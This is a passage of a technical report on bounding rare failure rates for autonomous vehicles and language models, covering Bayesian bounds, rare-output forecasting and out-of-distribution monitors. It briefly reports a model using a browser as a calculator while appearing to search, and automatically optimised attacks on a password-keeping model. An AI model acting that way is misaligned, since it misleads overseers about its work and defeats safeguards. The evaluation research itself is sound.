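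t = 1 + ((1 − θ) ÷ θ) × e^(−t)

and the largest possible value of E is (t − 1) ÷ n.

For θ = 0.9, t is about 1.039, so 3,000 clean encounters give an expected failure probability of at most 0.039 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. For θ = 0.5, t is about 1.278 and the bound is about 9.3 × 10⁻⁵. A theorem that Zhao and colleagues quote gives the same formula when the engineering goal is set to zero.

Spreading the doubt over several values of x cannot produce a worse result. If the numerator is at most M times the denominator for every x, this remains true when both are averaged over x with any shared set of weights, and therefore for every prior that fits the belief.

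Both bounds are below the target of 1 in 10,000, but each is an average over the failure rates the assessor still considers possible, not a 95% limit on q. In the worst case for θ = 0.9, the assessor ends up assigning a 96.2% probability to the vehicle never failing and a 3.8% probability to it failing in about 1 in 2,900 encounters, more than three times the permitted rate. The weighted average of these two rates is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, although the assessor assigns no probability to the vehicle having that rate.

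To find the confidence that the vehicle meets the target, the assessor has to look for a different worst case. The doubt now does most damage just above 1 in 10,000, where a clean record is most likely for a vehicle that misses the target. The results are:

| Belief that the vehicle never fails | Expected failure probability, at most | Confidence that the target is met, at least | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence |
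|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% | about 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 57% | about 29,400 |

With a belief of 0.5, the expected failure probability looks acceptable even though the assessor can be only 57% confident that the vehicle meets the target. Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is worst for every purpose, and that using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. In the first row, an assessor who reused the prior that is worst for the expected value would calculate 96% confidence and wrongly conclude that the vehicle met a 95% requirement.

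The expected value is suitable for decisions that depend on average harm, such as how many incidents to plan for. If the acceptance criterion requires 95% confidence in a rate, the safety case has to use a bound at that confidence level instead.

### Where the prior belief could come from

The benefit of this method depends almost entirely on the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many fatality-free miles would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a car is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million.

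To estimate the probability that a system is free of safety faults, an assessor could look at similar systems that passed similar checks and find what fraction proved free of such faults after long operation, then lower that figure somewhat because the historical data may not be fully relevant. High confidence that a system has no safety faults is easiest to defend for a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It would be very hard to justify 90% confidence that a learned camera system on city streets never fails.

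A belief that q is merely very low is more realistic and raises the bound only slightly. If the operator is 90% confident that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters, the bound on the expected failure probability rises by almost exactly 1 in 100,000, to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. But no number of encounters without failure can then justify confidence in a rate below 1 in 100,000, because the operator's stated belief doesn't specify how likely lower rates are.

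The prior belief also has to account for novel patterns. It is likely to be too high if it comes from simulations and reviews that miss the same patterns the designers missed. The operator cannot use the 3,000 clean encounters both to form this belief and to update it.

A reviewer can also work backwards from the required confidence to the prior belief it depends on. With 3,000 failure-free encounters, reaching 95% confidence in the target requires a prior belief of at least 0.93 that the vehicle never fails. The reviewer can then judge whether the other evidence in the safety case supports 0.93.

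A single harmful failure refutes the belief that the vehicle never fails, so a bound based on that belief no longer holds. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that even the best car has a small risk of a fatal accident, which they put at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. In one of their examples, the car needs 3.88 billion miles after one death to support a claim that would need 1.15 billion under a uniform prior, which treats all values of the rate as equally likely. The larger figure depends heavily on the 10⁻¹⁵, because a death would be very unlikely in a car that safe, and the worst-case assessor therefore takes it as strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

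Developers can also use the method to decide how far to expand a deployment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers the probability that software survives a given number of further demands. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the delivery vehicle never fails, 3,000 encounters without a failure imply at least a 97% chance of another 3,000. For an assessor who starts with almost no knowledge, the chance is about 50%. Bishop and colleagues propose *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation supports longer predictions. This limits the risk if the initial belief was wrong, but people on the street still bear the remaining risk while the evidence accumulates.

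### Dividing the input space into cells

If a vehicle passes one encounter, a slightly different version of the same scene might still defeat it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to include such variations. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure probability = sum over cells of (share of operation in the cell × failure rate within the cell)

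The method has four steps:

1. Measure how close two inputs with different correct answers can be, and make the cells smaller than that, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate each cell's share of operation by fitting a smooth distribution to operational data.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how often the model misclassifies them.
4. Add up the weighted results and calculate an upper limit from the uncertainty of the estimates.

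Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem with only two input numbers, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The unweighted average failure rate over the cells is 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in operation raises the average to 0.49%, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are common.

The paper's printed upper limit, 0.4899%, is barely above its estimate of 0.4891%. With the listed variance, the paper's formula gives about 0.88%. Either the column labelled variance contains standard deviations, or the calculation left out a square root.

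For novel patterns, the main weakness is in the cells with no collected data. The correct answer there is unknown, so the method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method records no failures in it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong where a model has regions of very poor performance. The assumption may also help explain why the model's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. If the test data came from the same distribution as the inputs in operation, 1.8% would already be a fair estimate of the failure rate.

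The method is also hard to apply to inputs with many dimensions, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle has to recognise six objects in a water tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Each camera image consists of 196,608 numbers, so even dividing the range of each number in half would create 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational frequencies in that smaller space, and tested a random selection of cells.

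The estimates stabilised as Dong and colleagues tested more cells. They also showed that *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on slightly altered inputs chosen to fool it, made the underwater detector more reliable. In a second case study, a real ground robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

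For images, however, the method selected cells only from those around images already collected, so it could not select a cell for an object unlike anything in the data. The results are useful evidence about small variations on familiar scenes, but they do not bound the failure rate on unseen ones, and an operator should not use them as a bound.

### When the bounds are void

The rule of three and conservative Bayesian inference both fail if engineers choose the tests. If the operator stages 30,000 encounters on a test track and the vehicle passes them all, the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to encounters drawn from the engineers' test plan. The result is still useful, especially if the staged encounters are harder than real ones, but somebody has to argue that they are, and the argument has to cover patterns nobody has thought of. Koopman and Wagner warn that a road campaign has the same problem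 if the developer drives only "easy" miles. The cell method can correct for known differences because it takes the frequencies from separate operational data, but it cannot reliably weight a pattern missing from those data.

A change to the model invalidates all three bounds in their simple form, so the operator cannot add the 20,000 older logs to the 3,000 newer encounters and divide 3 by 23,000. A safety case can reuse some of the old evidence, but only with an explicit argument that the new version is no worse.

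A change in operation also invalidates the bounds, even if the software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough for the human-level claim above, and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. In the cell method, the operator can replace the old frequencies with new ones, as long as the new streets contain no scenes outside the tested cells.

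Dependence between demands makes the limits too optimistic. In the earlier example with 120 sites, the 3,000 encounters count as only 120 in the worst case, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 1,000.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to derive bounds that do not assume independent tests. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that under some prior beliefs, a growing number of failure-free runs eventually lowers the assessor's confidence. This can happen because an extremely long run without failures can be more likely from a mediocre system whose successes come in long streaks than from a good system whose rare failures occur independently.

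Failures that nobody notices make the record look cleaner than it is. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of harmful failures, then n encounters with no noticed failure limit d × q, where q is the true failure rate. The rule of three therefore gives a limit on q of 3 ÷ (n × d). If reviewers notice half of the failures, 3,000 clean encounters support a limit of only 1 in 500. The fraction may be much smaller for a chat assistant, because a person who follows wrong advice about a medicine may never connect the harm with the advice. If evaluators notice only 1 in 20 harmful answers, 3,000 apparently clean answers support a limit of only 1 in 50.

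A failure log that doesn't record the type of each failure can make an assessor too optimistic, even when the assessor considers the result conservative. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. Recording the type makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can matter after a single failure. If the log says only that a failure occurred, the assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. If the log gives the type, and the assessor has stated only a minimum for the combined failure rate, no number of successes is enough, because the worst-case prior then includes a good monitor that never makes that type of mistake, and the observed failure rules that monitor out. With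 a separate minimum for each type, the required number of successes becomes finite again.

Salako and Muhammad also describe why some failures are hard to classify. When a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation, and the result depends on how the simulation models other road users. Before applying any of these bounds, a reviewer should therefore ask who classified each encounter as failure-free and what information they had.

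## Extrapolating from small evaluations to large-scale use

People send chat assistants far more requests than any developer can test. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) suggests the figure is now higher. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests. A model that answers harmfully once in 100 million messages would do so about 25 times a day at the 2025 volume. By the rule of three, developers would need 300 million test answers with no harmful ones to show that the rate is no higher than that.

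*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures from a small test in which none occurs. The method measures how close each request comes to causing a failure, instead of recording only whether it did.

### The failure probability of a single request

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request, sent 1,000 times, can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. Developers can estimate p by sampling many answers to the request and counting the harmful ones. If the unwanted behaviour is producing a specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

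The expected number of harmful answers is the sum of every request's probability of producing one, and a few high-probability requests often make up most of it. Suppose that 10 requests in a million each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the others each have a 1 in 10 million chance. The ten account for one expected harmful answer, and the other 999,990 together account for about 0.1. A random test of 1,000 of these requests has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

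Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found this kind of concentration in school maths problems they generated from templates. In 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures on one problem about juggling, the fraction 2/7 was in the same place. Failures were more evenly spread for some other templates and models. Jones and colleagues also found that harm can be likely overall even when no single request has a high p, because many small probabilities add up.

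They forecast three quantities for n future requests: the highest p among them, the share with a p above some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if each request gets one answer. The last of these is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

To forecast the highest p, the method first converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

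The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. According to *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, the highest of many random values tends to follow one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. In the *Gumbel* family, the logarithm of S approaches a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave like this, by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training and because the line fits their data well. The assumption could therefore fail for another model or behaviour.

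The developer finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q be the score that one request in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n and ln S(Q) = −ln n. Substituting this into the line gives

−ln n = a × Q + b

Q = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

and the corresponding probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, we use the line through these two points, which has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For n = 1 million, Q is about −1.07 and p is about 5%. The model would probably have passed the whole test, but it should fail about one time in 20 on the worst request in a million.

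The same result follows from counting powers of ten. When requests became ten times rarer, p went from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter. The straight line implies that it shrinks by a quarter with every further factor of ten, from 3 to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27, and 10^(−1.27) is about 5%. For one request in a billion, the forecast is 29%. If the exponent shrank by a tenth each time, that forecast would be only 2.5%, so it is very sensitive to the slope, which was estimated from ten points.

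Jones and colleagues give the formula as −(ln n − b) ÷ a, which appears to be a sign error. With the numbers above, that version would put p for the worst request in 1,000 at 97%, but the value in the test was 0.1%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance. They compared the method with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the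 top ten.

| | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest p, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of these forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the share of requests above a threshold, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were reported to be within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method is usually roughly right, but its misses can be very large, and a developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts will miss.

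An unbiased method would be too low half the time, but the straight line is too low only 34% of the time, so it tends to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum trace an upward bias to the standard way of estimating S for the highest scores, which makes the fitted line too steep on average. For a safety case, overestimating is better than underestimating.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for harmful content anywhere in them. Their forecasts of whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of producing harmful content were correct 75% of the time.

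None of these forecasts went beyond 1,000 times the number of requests tested. One day of ChatGPT use involves more than a million times as many requests as a 1,000-request test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such volumes, but an error in the slope matters more the further the forecast extends, and in one application they found that their overestimates also grew with distance.

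A good fit in a small evaluation is weak evidence that an estimate will hold at larger scale. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated how quickly the highest toxicity scores of a model's answers tail off. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to change the shape of the tail considerably, and the fitted curves passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimated change was about 30 times smaller.

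### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The probability that a model produces one fixed sentence is a poor measure of the probability of harm, because the model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the probability of any harmful answer, using another model to judge which answers are harmful.

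Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was tested on 313 plainly harmful requests, none of which used a trick to get around a model's safeguards. When it gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once.

With so many answers, even rare errors by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so such errors probably do not explain most of the 74%.

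Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a substitute model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to write it:

estimate of p = (1 ÷ k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the substitute)

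where k is the number of answers drawn. Suppose the real model answers a request harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the substitute 1 time in 10, with every harmful answer 1,000 times likelier under the substitute. Among 500 answers from the substitute, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth, so the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, there would be a 95% chance of finding nothing.

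Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. Its estimate will also usually be too low if the real model has a way of answering harmfully that the substitute model almost never uses.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. They report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the event and so returns an estimate of zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence of safety. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate the probability may be better for auditing catastrophic failures.

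In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme responses without using the model's weights. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations of these, and repeat. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability that a random prompt produces a response at least as extreme as those kept at the end, so three stages that each keep a tenth correspond to 1 in 1,000. However, their prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, and they warn that these probabilities do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

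### A forecast for held-out requests

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the worst rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of giving a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A developer who tests only one version of each request may therefore learn little about how the model will respond to real users.

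To see whether the estimates could predict behaviour on new requests, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for later use. Let F be the share of evaluation requests with a p no higher than some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold is then

1 − Fⁿ

If one evaluation request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will too. Forecasts like this closely matched the results on the held-out requests.

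The test was easy, though, because with 25 rewordings of each request, a random split almost certainly puts some of every request's rewordings in both parts. The method therefore only had to predict new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If no evaluation request exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. Jones and colleagues' straight line, by contrast, extends beyond the highest observed value, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates of p could improve it.

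### When a kind of request is missing

Both studies assume that the evaluation requests come from the same distribution as later ones. Even then, a small sample can miss a whole kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a model that must keep a password secret. Automatically optimised attacks made up only 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a later set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the scores of the ordinary prompts cannot predict the scores of the attacks.

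They also found that forecasts were too low on real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the later set of prompts was only eight times as large as the test set.

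Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, perhaps because all the requests about a given substance came from the same model following the same instructions. Real users are much more varied. A developer should therefore treat these forecasts as estimates for rare requests of the kinds tested, not as limits on the harm from other kinds.

If each of the delivery vehicle's encounters were scored by how close it came to harm, such as by the smallest gap between the vehicle and a worker, the operator could extrapolate from 3,000 encounters to a million similar ones. But the extrapolation would give no information about a layout that was absent from the 3,000.

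Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password task. A gentler version, which changed the model very little, cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But the training needs a large set of prompts that already includes the rare kind, so it cannot help with kinds of prompts that nobody has collected.

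### Past usage, beta tests and updated forecasts

Jones and colleagues suggest building the evaluation set from past usage. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI show that this can work well for fairly common failures. They took real conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

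For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption for eight of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that arise only with new features, because the old conversations contain no requests that use those features.

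A small beta test collects current requests, including some that use the new features, but it cannot show how requests will change later, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, so a test lasting a few weeks will include too few of the tasks they eventually try.

Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast during operation. Developers could track the highest p so far to see how close the model has come to a failure, and refit the line as requests arrive to estimate how much longer they can run the service at low risk. The forecast would then extrapolate less far and include new kinds of request as they appear. But estimating p takes extra computation for every request, so a developer would probably have to score only a sample. At 2.5 billion messages a day,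 a kind of request that makes up 1 in 10 million messages would occur about 250 times a day. A developer who scored a random million messages each day would miss it on nine days out of ten.

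## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

An operator who knows roughly how often the delivery vehicle will meet unseen kinds of road works still has to decide what the vehicle should do when it meets one. A *run-time monitor* checks during operation whether an input is unlike those for which developers tested the system. If it raises an alarm, the vehicle switches to a *fallback*, a safer action such as slowing down or stopping. Engineers can plan and test the response to an alarm even though they cannot plan for a specific layout that nobody has imagined.

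The monitor splits the harm rate on unseen patterns into parts that engineers can examine separately:

harm rate on unseen patterns = m × h + (1 − m) × b

Here m is the *miss rate*, the share of encounters with unseen patterns that raise no alarm, h is the harm rate after a miss, and b is the harm rate of the fallback. Monitors also raise false alarms. If this happens in a fraction a of encounters with seen patterns, the fallback adds at most a × b to the harm rate on those patterns.

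### How monitors judge an input

Most monitors give each input a familiarity score and raise an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

The simplest score a monitor can use is the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The classifier calculates a raw number for each class, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The conversion depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, so 11, 3 and 2 give the same top probability (99.95%) as 3, −5 and −6, although the second set is much weaker evidence for any class. An *energy score* also depends on the size of the raw numbers. It is the negative of the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all the raw numbers z, which is about −11 for the first set and −3 for the second.

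Other monitors use the network's *features*, the list of numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. Developers store the features of the training images, and the monitor measures how far a new image's features are from their nearest stored neighbours or from the average of the closest class. The *Mahalanobis distance*, a common choice, accounts for how much the features of familiar images vary in each direction. These monitors fail if the network has learned to discard the detail that makes an input new. For example, a cone that a child is carrying may have almost the same features as a cone on the road.

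An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor raises an alarm if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

Developers can also train several models for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This takes more computation, and models trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer.

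Explicit checks of ODD conditions do not require machine learning. The vehicle can compare its position with a map of permitted streets, or its rain sensor's reading with a limit. These checks work for conditions that the ODD lists and a sensor can measure, but they do not detect a strange arrangement of cones, which violates none of those conditions.

Developers usually set a learned monitor's threshold so that the monitor accepts a chosen share of familiar inputs, such as 95%. As in conformal prediction, this controls the error rate on familiar inputs but provides no guarantee for unfamiliar ones.

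### Uncertainty wrappers

A single score does not distinguish familiar inputs that are hard to interpret from inputs outside the tested conditions, and the two call for different evidence. Heavy rain makes a familiar street harder to interpret, but developers can measure the effect by testing in rain. They have no comparable results if the vehicle leaves the area for which they tested it.

An *uncertainty wrapper* separately estimates the risk of error due to input quality and the probability that a model is being used outside its intended scope. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes one for a system that recognises traffic signs in Germany. The wrapper treats the recognition model as a black box. A decision tree sorts inputs by quality factors, such as rain, darkness or dirt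 on the lens, into groups with similar error rates, and developers use separate calibration data to estimate a cautious upper limit on each group's error rate. A second model estimates the probability that the vehicle is outside the intended scope, for example by checking whether its GPS position is in Germany. The wrapper combines the two results into one uncertainty estimate for the current input. Experts can read the decision tree and object to it, which they can't easily do with a neural network. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the same separation to numeric medical data.

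Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how this separation enters a safety case. Let p be the limit on the dangerous failure rate within scope and s the probability of being out of scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assume that the system always fails there:

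failure probability ≤ p × (1 − s) + s

In one example, a stop-sign detector is allowed to fail dangerously in at most 0.002 of cases. If s is 0.0005, that leaves about 0.0015 for p. If half of the out-of-scope cases are vehicles that have left Germany, and a GPS check catches 99% of those, the undetected part of s falls to about 0.00025 and p can rise to about 0.00175.

Kläs and colleagues give no such numerical credit to learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because developers have examples only from inside the scope and so can measure false alarms but not misses. They still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence. The unmeasured misses are a problem for the delivery vehicle, because a novel layout on a permitted street in dry daylight passes every explicit check, and a decision tree based on rain and darkness would rate it among the easiest inputs.

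### Why detection cannot be complete

A classifier that separates cones from barriers learns from examples of both, but a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs has examples only of familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs have no fixed distribution from which anyone could collect examples.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper that proved limits on what any detector can achieve. They call detection *learnable* over a set of possible distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs if some algorithm approaches the best achievable error on every distribution in the set as its training data grows. Detection is not learnable if the set includes all possible distributions, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in some of them. They prove that it can also be unlearnable without any overlap. They conclude that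 nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) explains that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Without this gap, it is not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because any finite set of familiar examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two. A layout that differs from a familiar one only in which side of the cones is open may leave no such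 gap.

These theorems rule out a guarantee for all cases, but a monitor could still work well in a particular city. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have convenient properties.

A detector that flagged every unfamiliar input could still raise unnecessary alarms and miss dangers. It would flag pink cones that the vehicle may pass without difficulty, but not an ordinary row of orange cones that hides an open trench. A benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. *ClusterMine* (2025) includes Places, a set of supposedly unfamiliar images of which about 60% overlap in content with the known classes. The detector that scored best on Places scored worst on a hand-checked set with almost no overlap. A low alarm rate is also weak evidence that the evaluation set was adequate, since Pal and colleagues point out that valid but rarely sampled conditions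 may not look anomalous.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers test detectors by mixing familiar images with images from other datasets. They often set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the familiar images, then report its miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that divides unfamiliar datasets into "near" ones, which differ subtly from the familiar images, and "far" ones, which differ greatly.

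*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares 12 detectors on a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The first row below shows the detector with the lowest average miss rate. The other rows show a detector from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) that compares images with written labels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photos of animals and objects.

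| Source | Familiar images | Misses on a "far" set | Misses on a "near" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | ImageNet | 15% (iNaturalist, nature photos) | 70% (SSB-hard) |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | 18% (Textures) | 61% (NINCO) |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-100 | 0.01% (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 60% (CIFAR-10) |
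| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-10 | 0.00% (MNIST) | 37% (CIFAR-100) |

A detector that almost never mistakes a handwritten digit for a familiar photo can thus miss three out of five photos of unfamiliar classes. The likely reason, according to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), is that unfamiliar natural images had essentially the same range of scores as familiar ones, so no threshold could separate them well. The near and far labels are only a rough guide, however. The detector in the first row missed 43% of the images in Textures, a far dataset, and 42% of those in NINCO, a near one.

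Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from labelling errors. They examined ImageNet images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of these images. This is an extreme case, because people had already mistaken every one of them for a known class. But the delivery vehicle's operator should worry about just this kind of input, such as a novel road-works layout that somebody could easily mistake for a familiar one.

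Making a classifier more accurate does not always make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) paired 21 detectors with 56 versions of one network, each trained differently. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly. No detector was best for every version, so an operator should test the detector again whenever the classifier changes.

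Results from another field are also a poor basis for choosing a monitor. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), an audit of 17 domains, the detector with the best average had a worst-case miss rate of 96%. A method that improves detection of subtle differences can also weaken detection of other inputs. An add-on in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) improved all 18 detectors on SSB-hard with each of seven classifiers, but with two classifiers it made half the detectors slightly worse on Textures.

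### Testing a monitor on withheld categories

Nobody can sample the unknown, as Kläs and colleagues rightly say, but developers can make some known categories unknown to the monitor. They remove every example of, say, 14 kinds of road works from the data used to train the vehicle's models and the monitor, and fix the threshold without them. They then present the 14 kinds and count how many the monitor misses. A category counts as missed if the monitor raises no alarm in at least one of its test encounters.

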